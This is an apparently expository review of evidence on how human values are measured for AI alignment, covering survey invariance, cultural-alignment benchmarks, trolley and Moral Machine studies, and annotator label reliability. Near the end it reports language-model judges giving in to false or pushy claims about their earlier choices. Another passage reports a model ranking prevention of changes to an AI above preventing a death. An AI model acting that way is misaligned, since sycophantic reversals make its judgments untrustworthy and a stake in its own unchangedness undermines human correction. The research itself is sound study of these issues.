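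They were replying to *Non-invariance?* (Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues, 2023, first published online in 2021), which argued that the tests themselves can mislead. Answers can't vary much when nearly everyone chooses the same end of a scale. Suppose 2% of people in one country accept abortion and 30% accept divorce. Even if everyone who accepts abortion also accepts divorce, the correlation between the two answers can't exceed 0.22. In a country where the figures are 50% and 60%, it could reach 0.82. Researchers might conclude from a test that the questions mean different things in the two countries when only the levels of acceptance differ.

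Meuleman and colleagues answer that some statistical methods designed for scales with a few ordered options avoid this problem. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), in *Against the Mainstream*, maintain that the failures are an artefact of the scales and offer a mathematical proof. The arithmetic is certainly right, but it shows only that people could have understood the questions in the same way despite a failed test, not that they did.

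The exchange has sometimes been heated. In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* (2016), the sociologist Maksim Rudnev recalls testing the older self-expression index and finding so much variation between countries that the statistical models did not converge. In a reply that Rudnev published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), Welzel complains that scholars dismiss useful indices because their questions don't correlate neatly, regardless of what else the indices predict.

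Bratt ran a more practical test, comparing simple national averages for trust with scores that adjust for differences in how the questions work. The data cover 546,954 people in 39 countries over eleven rounds of the European Social Survey. In each round, the two measures correlated across countries at 0.983 or higher. This supports Welzel's side, at least for fairly similar countries and a few well-tested questions. But the simple averages made the results look more precise than they were. In Belgium, the two measures of political trust also correlated at only 0.79 over time.

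Bratt also found that the invariance test missed the effect of removing the interviewers. For social trust, it flagged 7% of the model's parameters in the tenth round, slightly fewer than in the rounds before and after. If removing the interviewer lowers the answers to all the trust questions by about the same amount, the test can't distinguish the change from a real fall in trust. Passing an invariance test is therefore useful evidence, but not proof, that averages are comparable.

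### Turning surveys into "cultural alignment" scores

AI researchers have mostly accepted these surveys as comparable across countries. Durmus and colleagues built GlobalOpinionQA from international survey questions to compare the probability a model gives each answer with the share of people in each country who chose it. Others have placed models on the Inglehart–Welzel map. In 2024, Tao and colleagues found that five GPT models landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

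Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, used the European Social Survey instead, partly because models have probably seen the World Values Survey's questions and results in training. They asked ten recent models 47 questions, 20 times each, and compared each model's most common answers with those of 50,116 people. For each question, the alignment score is:

1 − (distance between the two answers / number of options)

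On a five-point question, a person who answers 4 and a model that answers 2 get a score of 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. Averaging over the questions that every model answered gives one score for each person-model pair.

A model can score well on this measure by always choosing the middle option. If people's answers are spread evenly over five options, a model that always answers 3 scores 0.76 on average, while one that always answers 5 scores 0.60. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large had the two highest overall scores, and both tended to choose the middle option. Wightman and colleagues checked for this problem and concluded that it didn't explain their main findings about groups, but this tendency makes the ranking of models hard to interpret.

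The models' answers agreed most with those of people in Sweden and least with those of people in Bulgaria. The gap in agreement was 0.09, or less than half a step on a five-point question, but larger than the gap between groups defined by education, income, religion or any other social characteristic studied. Adjusting for the make-up of each country's population hardly changed the differences between countries.

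Giving human questionnaires to language models raises another problem. A careful questionnaire includes some reversed items. For example, someone who agrees that tradition matters should disagree that it is outdated. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites evidence that people's scores on the two kinds of item correlate negatively, as they should, at between −0.69 and −0.82. For language models, the correlation was between +0.61 and +0.81, so models that tended to agree with a statement also tended to agree with its opposite. Response bias accounted for 9% to 16% of the variation in people's answers but 81% to 90% in models' answers.

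A model may not have the value structure that a questionnaire assumes. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes work by Rozen and colleagues, who found that models' answers fitted established theories of human values only when the prompt gave the model a personality.

### How much the score depends on the question format

Khan and colleagues tested five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. Neither change affects what a question means, but the models' answers often shifted by more than human answers typically vary between countries (a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

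Khan and colleagues also re-examined a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, and it favoured some countries. When they added a neutral option, it chose that option every time. This shows that the reported ranking depended on forbidding a tie. It doesn't prove that the forced choices were meaningless, because the neutral answers could be a trained response to an obviously sensitive question.

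The tone of the instructions can also change a model's answers. Nguyen and Ahmad gave 12 models the ten questions from the Inglehart–Welzel map, with instructions written in neutral, friendly and combative tones. Ten models answered enough questions to be placed on the map, and with neutral instructions all ten, including four Chinese models, landed in the self-expression half. This confirms the broad finding of Tao and colleagues, at least for questions in English. But changing the tone moved one model, Mistral-7B, by 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries, while another moved by only 0.1.

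Nguyen and Ahmad also compared the noise in each model's answers with the differences between models:

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeated runs + variation between prompts) / variation between models

The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, or 42%, but adding the two kinds of noise overstates their combined effect if they are independent. The ratio can also be high because the models agree with one another, and they might still differ clearly from a particular country. The 42% figure is therefore better evidence against ranking models by culture than against the general finding that they lean Western.

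Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer whether homosexuality or abortion could be justified, and AceGPT, a model designed for Arabic speakers, refused to answer the question about national pride. These are among the questions that best distinguish cultures, so leaving them out would distort a model's position.

Changing the task affects language models' choices more than rewording the question does. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. In one experiment, the models chose which of two countries better fit a trait, such as being "cooler" or more democratic. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task significantly altered the choices in 37% of comparisons, while rephrasing the question did so in 10%.

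In a second experiment, models chose between 50 outcomes, such as saving a life, receiving money or preventing their own shutdown. The broad ranking of outcomes hardly changed with the task, with an average correlation of 0.96 between rankings. The rate at which a model would exchange one outcome for another was much less stable. For a typical pair, it was about 2.5 times as high in one task as in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing a death in six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, in two when writing a video script, and in none in the other tasks.

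Trhlik and colleagues leave open the possibility that a model writing a Reddit post may be guessing what such a post would argue rather than revealing what it would do elsewhere. This hardly affects someone reading the post, but it is a problem for anyone using a test in one setting to predict a model's behaviour in another. Asking the model questions without giving it a task doesn't solve the problem, because the answers in that condition were among the most unusual.

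### Steering a model towards a country's answers

Some developers try to make models answer like people from a particular country, either by describing such a person in the prompt or by training the model further on the country's survey answers. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* takes the second approach with a single question from the World Values Survey, chosen partly because answers to it varied more between countries than answers to the other questions considered. This variation makes improvement easy to detect, but matching a country's answers to one question is weak evidence that the model matches its other values, for the same reason that one Hofstede dimension can't predict the rest.

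Khan and colleagues asked models to answer as people from each of 15 countries would, and found that the models did this poorly. With a prompt taken from earlier research, the models' answers differed from real people's answers about six times as much as different countries' answers differed from one another. With a prompt optimised using examples of real answers, they still differed about twice as much.

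Models can also make countries look too similar. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' scores for all countries clustered near the middle of almost every dimension. A model that reproduced a country's average perfectly could still leave out the disagreements within it. *Aligned but Flattened* examines the trade-off between matching a culture and preserving its diversity.

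### Which comparisons are safe?

A developer can reasonably rely on large regional differences in attitudes to divorce, abortion and homosexuality, since these passed Sokolov's test across all the countries in the survey. The ranking of values within a country is also fairly reliable. In most societies, as in the Dutch study described earlier, people rank kindness near the top and power near the bottom, and a national tendency to give strong or moderate answers would not easily reverse that order.

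Before treating a small gap between two national averages as a difference in values, a researcher would need to know that both countries used the same kind of interview, that the translations were equivalent, and that the gap remained when the answers were reduced to "agree" and "disagree". Even the more reliable surveys often don't meet these conditions. According to Wightman and colleagues, earlier studies of Schwartz's questions in the European Social Survey found metric invariance, which isn't enough for comparing national averages.

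A single score for a nation's values would be the least useful measure, even if researchers could measure it perfectly. Fischer and Schwartz (2011) argue that values differ far more within countries than between them. Others, such as Akaliyski and colleagues (2021), defend nations as powerful cultural units, and Wightman and colleagues' results give them some support. For eight of the ten models, country alone explained 15% to 22% of the variation in how well a model matched an individual. With only Schwartz's questions, though, country explained much less for most models.

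Suppose that country accounts for 10% of the variation in how strongly people hold some value, and that one country's average is one standard deviation of country averages above the international mean while another's is one below. If one person is picked at random from each, the person from the higher-scoring country will hold the value more strongly only about 68% of the time. An assistant that inferred its users' values from their nationality would be wrong about which person holds the value more strongly in almost a third of such pairs.

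## Do moral dilemma experiments find the same judgments everywhere?

In moral dilemma experiments, people judge a particular case, such as whether to kill one person to save five, whereas surveys mostly ask about values in general terms. In the largest international study, people in all 42 countries ranked three versions of that dilemma in the same order. The share of people who accept the killing varies a great deal, both between countries and between experiments.

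### The switch and the footbridge

In the switch version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and someone can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Both actions kill one person to save five, but far more people accept diverting the trolley than pushing the man.

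Psychologists point to two differences between the cases. First, the man's death on the footbridge is a means of saving the five, because his body stops the trolley. The worker on the side track dies as a side effect, since the plan would work just as well if the track were empty. The doctrine of double effect, which Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers about, rests on this distinction. Second, pushing the man takes personal force, meaning physical effort against the victim, while pulling a lever does not.

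A third version of the trolley problem, the loop, helps to separate using someone as a means from physical contact. The side track curves back towards the five, so the trolley stops only because it hits the one worker. His death looks like a means of saving the five, although nobody touches him.

### Do the trolley results replicate?

In Many Labs 2, Klein and colleagues repeated two comparisons from a 2007 study by Hauser and colleagues, with about 7,000 people in one and 8,000 in the other. The first compared the switch case with the footbridge case. The second compared two loop cases that differ only in whether the man's body or a heavy object behind him stops the train.

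| Comparison | Accept death as a side effect | Accept death as a means | New d | Original d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch and footbridge | 71% | 17% | 1.35 | 2.50 |
| Two loop cases | 64% | 53% | 0.25 | 0.34 |

FORRT's entry on *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* lists the outcome as "mixed", presumably because the first effect was only about half as large in the replication as in the original study. Even so, that effect (d = 1.35) is more than twice as large as the framing effect that Many Labs 1 found in the disease problem. It was smaller among people who already knew this kind of dilemma (1.20) than among the rest (1.47).

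The gap was 54 percentage points in the first comparison and 11 in the second. Whether the harm is a means or a side effect therefore explains little of the footbridge result, unless it matters more when someone also uses force.

In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected answers from 70,000 website visitors, who each judged three versions of the trolley problem in random order. Averaged across countries, 81% would sacrifice the one person in the switch version, 72% in the loop version and 51% in the footbridge version. In every country, support for the sacrifice was highest in the switch version and lowest in the footbridge version.

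The 51% is hard to reconcile with the 17% in Many Labs 2. Awad and colleagues point to evidence that people born after 1990 accept the push more often, but the participants in Many Labs 2 were mostly young too. Many Labs 2 asked whether the action was permissible, whereas the website asked what the man should do, which should have lowered acceptance on the website, if anything. Self-selection may explain part of the gap, since about a third of the website's participants were young, college-educated men. The cases rank in the same order despite such differences between studies, but the percentages clearly vary.

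Acceptance of the sacrifice also varied between countries, and was higher where people can easily form new relationships and leave old ones, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.67 across 23 countries. Awad and colleagues suggest this is because people who endorse the sacrifice seem less trustworthy to others, and losing a friend is worse where friends are hard to replace. Researchers have shown this loss of trust only in Western societies, so the explanation is still a conjecture. If it is right, people's answers may partly reflect which opinions are socially safe to hold.

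### What held in Eastern, Southern and Western countries

In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) varied force and intention separately in 45 countries. To vary force, for example, one version has someone push a man off a bridge, and another has someone throw a switch that opens a trapdoor under him. Participants rated how acceptable the action was from 1 to 9, and also judged a similar dilemma about a speedboat.

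Personal force made the trolley sacrifice less acceptable in all three groups of countries. It lowered the average rating by 0.85 points in the Eastern group, 1.10 in the Southern group and 0.59 in the Western group. Using the victim's death as a means to save the others also lowered acceptability in all three.

The evidence is less consistent for a combined effect, in which force matters more when the death is a means of saving others. Bago and colleagues looked for a Bayes factor of at least 10. This factor compares how probable the data are if an effect exists with how probable they are if it doesn't. In the trolley dilemma, it was well above 10 in the Western countries, but 9.4 in the Southern countries and 0.6 in the Eastern ones. In the speedboat dilemma, it reached 10 only in the Western countries.

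This doesn't show that the combined effect is absent elsewhere. The team recruited 27,502 people but excluded 80.6% of them from the main analysis, most often because they already knew such dilemmas. That left 690 people in the Southern group and 323 in the Eastern group for this test, instead of the planned 1,800 each. When participants who knew the dilemmas were included, the evidence for the effect in the trolley dilemma became strong in the Southern group but stayed inconclusive in the Eastern group.

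Bago and colleagues also predicted that force and intention would matter more in collectivist cultures, where guilt and shame may play a larger part in social life. The Bayes factors were 1.2 and 0.9, so the data hardly favoured either side. An unplanned analysis without any exclusions gave moderate support in the speedboat dilemma (5.1) and less in the trolley dilemma (2.8). Overall, the evidence is too weak to confirm or rule out a link with collectivism.

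This pattern is widespread, but its cause is unknown. The best-known explanation, by Joshua Greene, is that the footbridge dilemma triggers a fast reaction against pushing someone, which slower reasoning rarely overrides. If so, rushing or distracting people should make them less willing to sacrifice one person for five. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) combined 68 studies with 14,003 participants and found an average effect of only 0.06 on a scale similar to Cohen's d, which was not statistically significant. Developers who want to correct for the footbridge judgment as a hasty error therefore have little evidence that it is hasty.

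### The Moral Machine

In 2016 a group based mainly at MIT launched the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed nearly 40 million decisions by 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

Visitors judged accidents in sets of 13. In each accident, the car would kill one group of up to five characters if it stayed on course and another if it swerved. In 12 of the 13, the groups differed in age, gender, fitness, social status, species or number. The site also randomly varied which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether a group was inside the car, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

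The table gives the average preferences listed in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024). Each number is the difference between two groups' chances of being spared.

| Who visitors preferred to spare | Difference in probability |
|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 |
| More people over fewer | 0.51 |
| Young over old | 0.49 |
| People crossing legally over jaywalkers | 0.35 |
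| Higher over lower social status | 0.35 |
| Fit over unfit | 0.16 |
| Women over men | 0.12 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 |
| Whoever survives if the car stays on course | 0.06 |

A difference of 0.49 means that when young and old people were on opposite sides, visitors spared the young about 75% of the time.

Awad and colleagues then sorted 130 countries by their preferences and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern is mostly Latin America and places with French influence. The preference for the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster, and the preference for humans over pets was weaker in the Southern. These clusters match known cultural regions quite well. But the method first put all nine preferences on a common scale, so a country's position on saving more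 lives counted no more than its position on swerving, which hardly mattered to anyone. Countries can therefore fall into different clusters even if they agree on most of what matters to them.

The visitors chose to take part, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as conclusive evidence of what a society wants. They think the sample resembles the tech-savvy people who are likely to adopt self-driving cars early.

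### What happens when people can choose equality

Visitors to the Moral Machine site could not say that a person's age or status shouldn't matter. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested how much this affected the results, using samples chosen to resemble the American and British populations. When participants had to pick a group, the results closely matched the Moral Machine's. This suggests that self-selection was not the main problem, at least in those two countries.

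Another group could also choose to treat both sides equally, and most did. When forced to choose, 87.7% would save women over men, but 97.9% of those who had the third option preferred equal treatment. The 87.7% looks much stronger than the 0.12 in the table because the two sides differed only in gender, so even a slight preference can decide nearly every choice.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. Bigman and Gray had tried a second wording with 843 Americans, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Support for equality fell, though it remained high for personal features:

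| Feature | Chose equal treatment, first wording | Chose it, second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 97.9% | 92.6% |
| Age | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| Number of people | 39.7% | 17.9% |

In reply, Awad and colleagues also released data from 585,531 visitors who had used sliders to show how much each feature should count, with the middle position meaning indifference. Visitors mostly still favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. But for social status, the most common position was the middle, even though their forced choices had produced a preference.

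The two sides still disagree about age. The sliders started near each visitor's earlier choices, and Paulo and colleagues suggest that people may have been reluctant to contradict themselves. They also point out that "equally" could mean either that the car ignores personal features and stays on course or that it picks a victim at random. Random choice would kill the larger group about half the time, which almost nobody wants.

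A later Swedish study supports the finding that age and blame matter, although it offered no equality option either. Habla, Kataria and colleagues (2024), in *Should it stay, or swerve?*, gave 1,317 people from a representative sample a story in which a rock falls in front of a car. The car can hit the rock, killing its passengers, or swerve and kill pedestrians. Participants spared the pedestrians in 78% of choices when everyone was an adult and nobody was at fault, 61% when the pedestrians were jaywalking, and 89% when the pedestrians were children. Each participant saw only one of these situations, so no one compared child pedestrians with adult pedestrians.

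The Swedish answers also show that people don't simply count lives. Only 20% of participants always saved the larger group. With one blameless adult on the road, the average participant wanted the car to swerve only if it carried about four passengers or more.

### Turning the answers into a voting rule

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used the Moral Machine data to build a system that could decide such cases automatically. It has four steps:

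1. Collect choices between pairs of outcomes.
2. Fit a model of each voter's preferences.
3. Average the models into one.
4. In an emergency, choose the outcome to which the averaged model gives the highest score.

The second step gives each voter a weight for each feature of an accident, such as the number of children or whether pedestrians are crossing legally. An outcome's score is the weighted sum of its features. The scores predict choices much as in the Bradley–Terry model, though the curve relating score differences to choice probabilities has a slightly different shape.

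Averaging speeds up decisions, but it can change which option wins. Suppose 60% of voters score A one point above B, and 40% score it two points below. On average, A scores 0.2 points below B (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2), so the system picks B. If the system instead took one vote from each voter's model, A would get about 51% of the votes, because a model has an 84% chance of choosing A when A is one point ahead and a 2% chance when A is two points behind.

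Such reversals were rare. Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model's choice with a vote among the individual models in 3,000 test cases. The two methods agreed 98.2% of the time when there were two possible outcomes and 95.1% when there were ten. This is good evidence for the third step. The fourth step rests on a proof that, given the averaged model, almost any common voting rule would accept the outcome with the highest score.

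The first two steps have much weaker support. Each of the 1.3 million voters made about 14 choices, too few to estimate 23 weights precisely. In a simulation with only ten weights, 30 choices per voter led to the right winner 84.3% of the time. The team couldn't run this check on the real data, since nobody knows what the actual voters would have decided together. The 98.2% therefore measures only how well the average represents the fitted models, not how well those models represent people.

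Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise from careless answers to cancel out. They also cite later work that estimated voters' weights more accurately by assuming voters resemble one another. But neither remedy corrects an error that most voters share. If the forced choices favour executives over homeless people, the system will learn to save executives, even though visitors rejected that preference on the sliders.

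Even an accurate average might be unfair. If the 60% and the 40% felt equally strongly, the majority would win every dispute of this kind. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) examines how the averaging treats minorities, and *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tests other voting rules on the same data, using a model of each country as a voter. The second paper warns that its results don't show such models are fit to automate moral decisions.

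Researchers also use the Moral Machine to test language models. *SimBench* (2025) tells a model that it is a user of the website and checks how well it simulates people's answers. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) compares the choices of specially trained models with the human averages. A close match shows that a model makes the same choices visitors made when they were forced to choose. A model that ignored social status would match less well, even though it would be closer to what many visitors said they wanted.

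### Do hypothetical answers predict what people do?

Habla and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Bonnefon and colleagues in which people approved of self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians, but did not want to buy one. Both answers were hypothetical, so the study shows a conflict between what people approve of and what they intend to buy, but not how they would act.

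Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets tested actual behaviour in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018). Participants could give an electric shock to one mouse or let five others receive it. The shock was fake, but they didn't know that. People who only imagined the situation were about twice as likely to refrain from shocking the single mouse as people who faced it. Participants' answers to hypothetical dilemmas didn't predict what they did, but did predict how they felt about the decision.

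A single choice about mice is a limited test. People reverse about one in seven dilemma judgments within a week or so, and a single action is probably just as inconsistent, so even a real link between judgment and conduct would look weak. Still, the experiment gives no reason to use dilemma answers to predict behaviour.

For some purposes, developers need people's judgments rather than a forecast of their behavior. A driver's swerve in a real crash is mostly reflex, so the designers of a self-driving car may learn more from what people think the car should do when they have time to consider the question.

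## Are people's choices between AI answers sound enough to train on?

Annotators who train language models mostly compare two answers to an everyday request, and rarely judge life-and-death dilemmas. Until recently, hardly anyone had checked whether they would choose the same answer twice. The few direct tests suggest that single labels contain a lot of error. Reward models can work despite many random mistakes, but collecting more labels doesn't correct a bias that annotators share or settle a disagreement between groups who want different things.

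### Asking annotators again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) reports the most direct retest. The researchers paid 87 people to judge answers to questions that the participants had previously asked ChatGPT. An AI model wrote two answers to each question, one using stored facts about the person and one without them. Participants could rate either answer as much better or slightly better, or say the two were about the same.

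Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First judgment | Same answer preferred three days later |
|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (74%) |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68%) |

If everyone is equally consistent, a 68% match rate means that annotators make their usual choice about 80% of the time, so about one label in five would contradict it. In the kidney experiments, about one choice in seven on contested pairs contradicted the participant's usual choice.

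The 68% is a rough estimate. The 75 comparisons came from only ten people, and even if they were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 77%. The gap between the "much better" and "slightly better" rows could easily be chance. A switch to "about the same" apparently counted as a failure to repeat, which makes people look less consistent than a forced choice would. But the researchers had selected pairs that differed substantially, and people might be less consistent on closer ones.

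The researchers then fitted and tested their reward model only on "much better" pairs. It correctly predicted 72.8% of choices by people it had not learned from, which they describe as approaching the 74% retest rate. But a model could exceed the retest rate. A retest compares two choices, either of which could be a slip, whereas a model that always predicted the person's usual choice would be wrong only when the person slipped. With a 74% retest rate, such a model would be right about 85% of the time.

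Other judgments of AI output can be steadier. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, which doesn't require deciding which answer is better. When they later saw some pairs again in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. But in *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator re-rated images after six months and agreed only moderately with the earlier ratings (a weighted kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect). Most of the changes were to a neighbouring score.

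### How often annotators agree with one another

Developers seldom retest annotators but often report how much different annotators agree. *DMoERM* (2024) puts the usual agreement rate for preference labels at 60% to 75%, and annotators reached nearly 80% in *TaP* (2025), where they could also declare a tie. When three people chose between replies in emotional conversations for *AttuneBench* (2026), pairs of them agreed only 58% of the time on average, and one pair agreed 49% of the time, no better than chance.

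These agreement rates reflect both annotators' mistakes and real differences in what they want. If two annotators agree 63% of the time, they might want the same thing and each make mistakes on about a quarter of the pairs, or they might make no mistakes and want different things. We can tell these cases apart only by retesting the same people.

Forced choices can also hide indifference. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared the judgments of trained experts and members of the public on 209 pairs of answers. The two groups agreed on 70% of the pairs and chose opposite answers on only 4.5%. In the rest, presumably, one group saw a tie where the other saw a winner. Forcing the annotators to pick would have turned those ties into ordinary preference labels. Indecision also shows in how people read. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that annotators who went back and forth between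 the two answers at least twice were more likely to disagree with others.

Some researchers estimate the number of wrong labels without asking people to judge the answers again. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used software that flags labels a trained model rates as implausible. It flagged 3.6% of the labels in HelpSteer, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, all datasets based on human judgments.

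The high figures probably overstate the error. HH-RLHF has 160,800 training pairs, but Pan and colleagues list exactly twice as many samples, so they apparently treated each answer as good or bad on its own. A decent answer that lost to an excellent one would then look mislabelled. The software may also flag a label because the model failed to learn what annotators cared about.

### Different scores for the same answer

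In *Position*, a conference paper written to argue a case, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) contend that much of RLHF treats noise as human values. They reanalysed two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. PRISM contains people's scores for AI answers in their own conversations. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful each of 150 requests was, from 0 to 100. Neither analysis used choices between two answers, and PluriHarms contains no AI answers.

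Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar prompts that the same person had rated. They measured similarity on a scale where 1 means identical, and called two ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

| Dataset | Similarity required | Inconsistent pairs of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.9 | 136 of 683 (20%) |
| PluriHarms | 0.7 | 240 of 673 (36%) |

Many of these ratings may not be inconsistent. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers, and a person can reasonably give different scores to different answers. An appendix gives a PRISM rate of 55% at the same similarity threshold, based on 43,933 pairs, with no explanation of why it is so much higher.

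All 673 PluriHarms observations come from seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of those pairs. Their judgments imply that in 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the person was right to give the more harmful prompt a clearly higher score.

The other three pairs, which they considered equivalent, are better evidence. People's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases.

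| What both prompts asked about | Average harm ratings | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |

For the app, individual differences went in both directions and so nearly cancelled out in the average. For the reactor, the average differed by 15 points between the two versions, and one person rated them 100 and 0. The higher-rated version mentions "ignoring alarms", while the other mentions maximising power output, so some people may have thought the requests differed in substance.

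In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues also found 44 cases where someone gave clearly different scores to exactly the same answer from the same model. They sorted these into four types:

| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
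| Measurement artefact | 4 | An answer that merely repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | An answer agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

The researchers relied heavily on subject matter to sort the cases. If they couldn't imagine anyone having a real preference about an answer, they called the scores non-attitudes, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases about greetings and similar small talk fell into that category. Scores might also vary because someone who finds a greeting perfectly adequate each time is unsure whether "adequate" means 50 or 100. Asking people to choose between two answers avoids that problem. The score of 10 is harder to explain this way.

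Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, and none of those four was a non-attitude. The direct evidence of non-attitudes therefore comes from small talk and simple facts, where a wrong label probably does little harm. The 44 cases also don't give a rate, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected only cases where the scores differed. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify the borderline cases differently.

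### Do inconsistent raters change the verdict on harm?

The most striking claim by Ghafouri and colleagues is that removing the most inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict for 18.6% of prompts. It rests on a different measure of inconsistency, which uses no repeated questions:

inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within one theme / variance expected if the same person's ratings were grouped at random

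This measure can penalise careful judgment. Suppose one person rates five prompts about child safety at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because some are much worse than others, while another rates them all at 95. The first person's ratings vary more within the theme, so that person will usually look less consistent. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts with different levels of harm, so a good rater's scores should vary.

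Raters who were more inconsistent than average scored prompts about 13 points less harmful than the other raters did. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgments tend to be more permissive, but these raters might just distinguish more between mild and serious requests.

The team simulated panels of five raters and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels of only the more consistent raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and panels of only the less consistent raters changed it on 11. Removing the less consistent raters therefore changed 17 of 150 verdicts, or 11%, but the published figure is 18.6%. That is close to the share for both groups of changes combined (28 of 150). The published figure could still be right if the simulation left out some prompts, but the paper doesn't mention this.

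About 64% of the prompts were meant to be borderline, so verdicts should flip more easily than in ordinary safety data. The simulation shows that the choice of raters matters on such prompts, but not that the raters left after filtering give better verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters would improve a reward model.

### When nobody notices a swapped choice

In 2005, psychologists showed people pairs of faces, asked which they preferred, and then secretly swapped the photographs. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many explained why they liked a face they had rejected. Psychologists call this failure choice blindness.

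Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran the same test on 50 people comparing AI answers from HH-RLHF. Each person judged 20 pairs. For four of those pairs, Wu then presented the answer the person had rejected as the one they had chosen, and asked them to explain why it was better. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed.

The explanations varied more than the 91% suggests:

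- 69 described features of the answer the person had really chosen.
- 42 described the substituted answer.
- 71 were too vague to match to either answer.
- 18 pointed out the swap.

In ordinary annotation, the computer records a choice when the annotator clicks, and nobody swaps it afterwards. A person can choose for good reasons and then forget which of two unfamiliar texts they picked, especially if the page no longer shows both. The 69 explanations that fit the original choice suggest that many people remembered something about it. The 91% is therefore not an estimate of how many labels are wrong or would change on a retest.

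The experiment does show that asking annotators to confirm or explain their labels would be a poor way to catch mistakes. Software can also reverse labels by accident. Wu describes a scoring error that affected which answer counted as better in nearly half of the examples in UltraFeedback, a popular dataset of AI-generated ratings. Developers found the error only months after the dataset's release, when they inspected the data by hand.

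The unswapped choices are more relevant to label quality. On these, Wu's participants agreed with the original HH-RLHF labels only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers who made the dataset had agreed with their own annotators about 63% of the time. We can't tell from these figures whether anyone was mistaken, or who.

Wu then tested 15 language models as judges. After a model had chosen an answer and given its reasons, Wu calmly but falsely told it that it had preferred the other one. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. All of them could reread their earlier reasons. When Wu had the models state a choice without reasons, four became significantly easier to mislead. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%, while six models still caught nearly every false claim.

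Open disagreement had a stronger effect. Wu accurately told the models which answer they had chosen, but added that the other was much better and that they should reconsider. Among the 13 models for which Wu ran this test correctly, the median model gave in 91% of the time. This doesn't mean that 91% of AI-generated labels are unreliable, because automated labelling systems don't normally challenge the judge's choice. The effect could matter if a judge sees somebody else's opinion before choosing. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, are older than the leading ones of late 2026, so current rates may differ.

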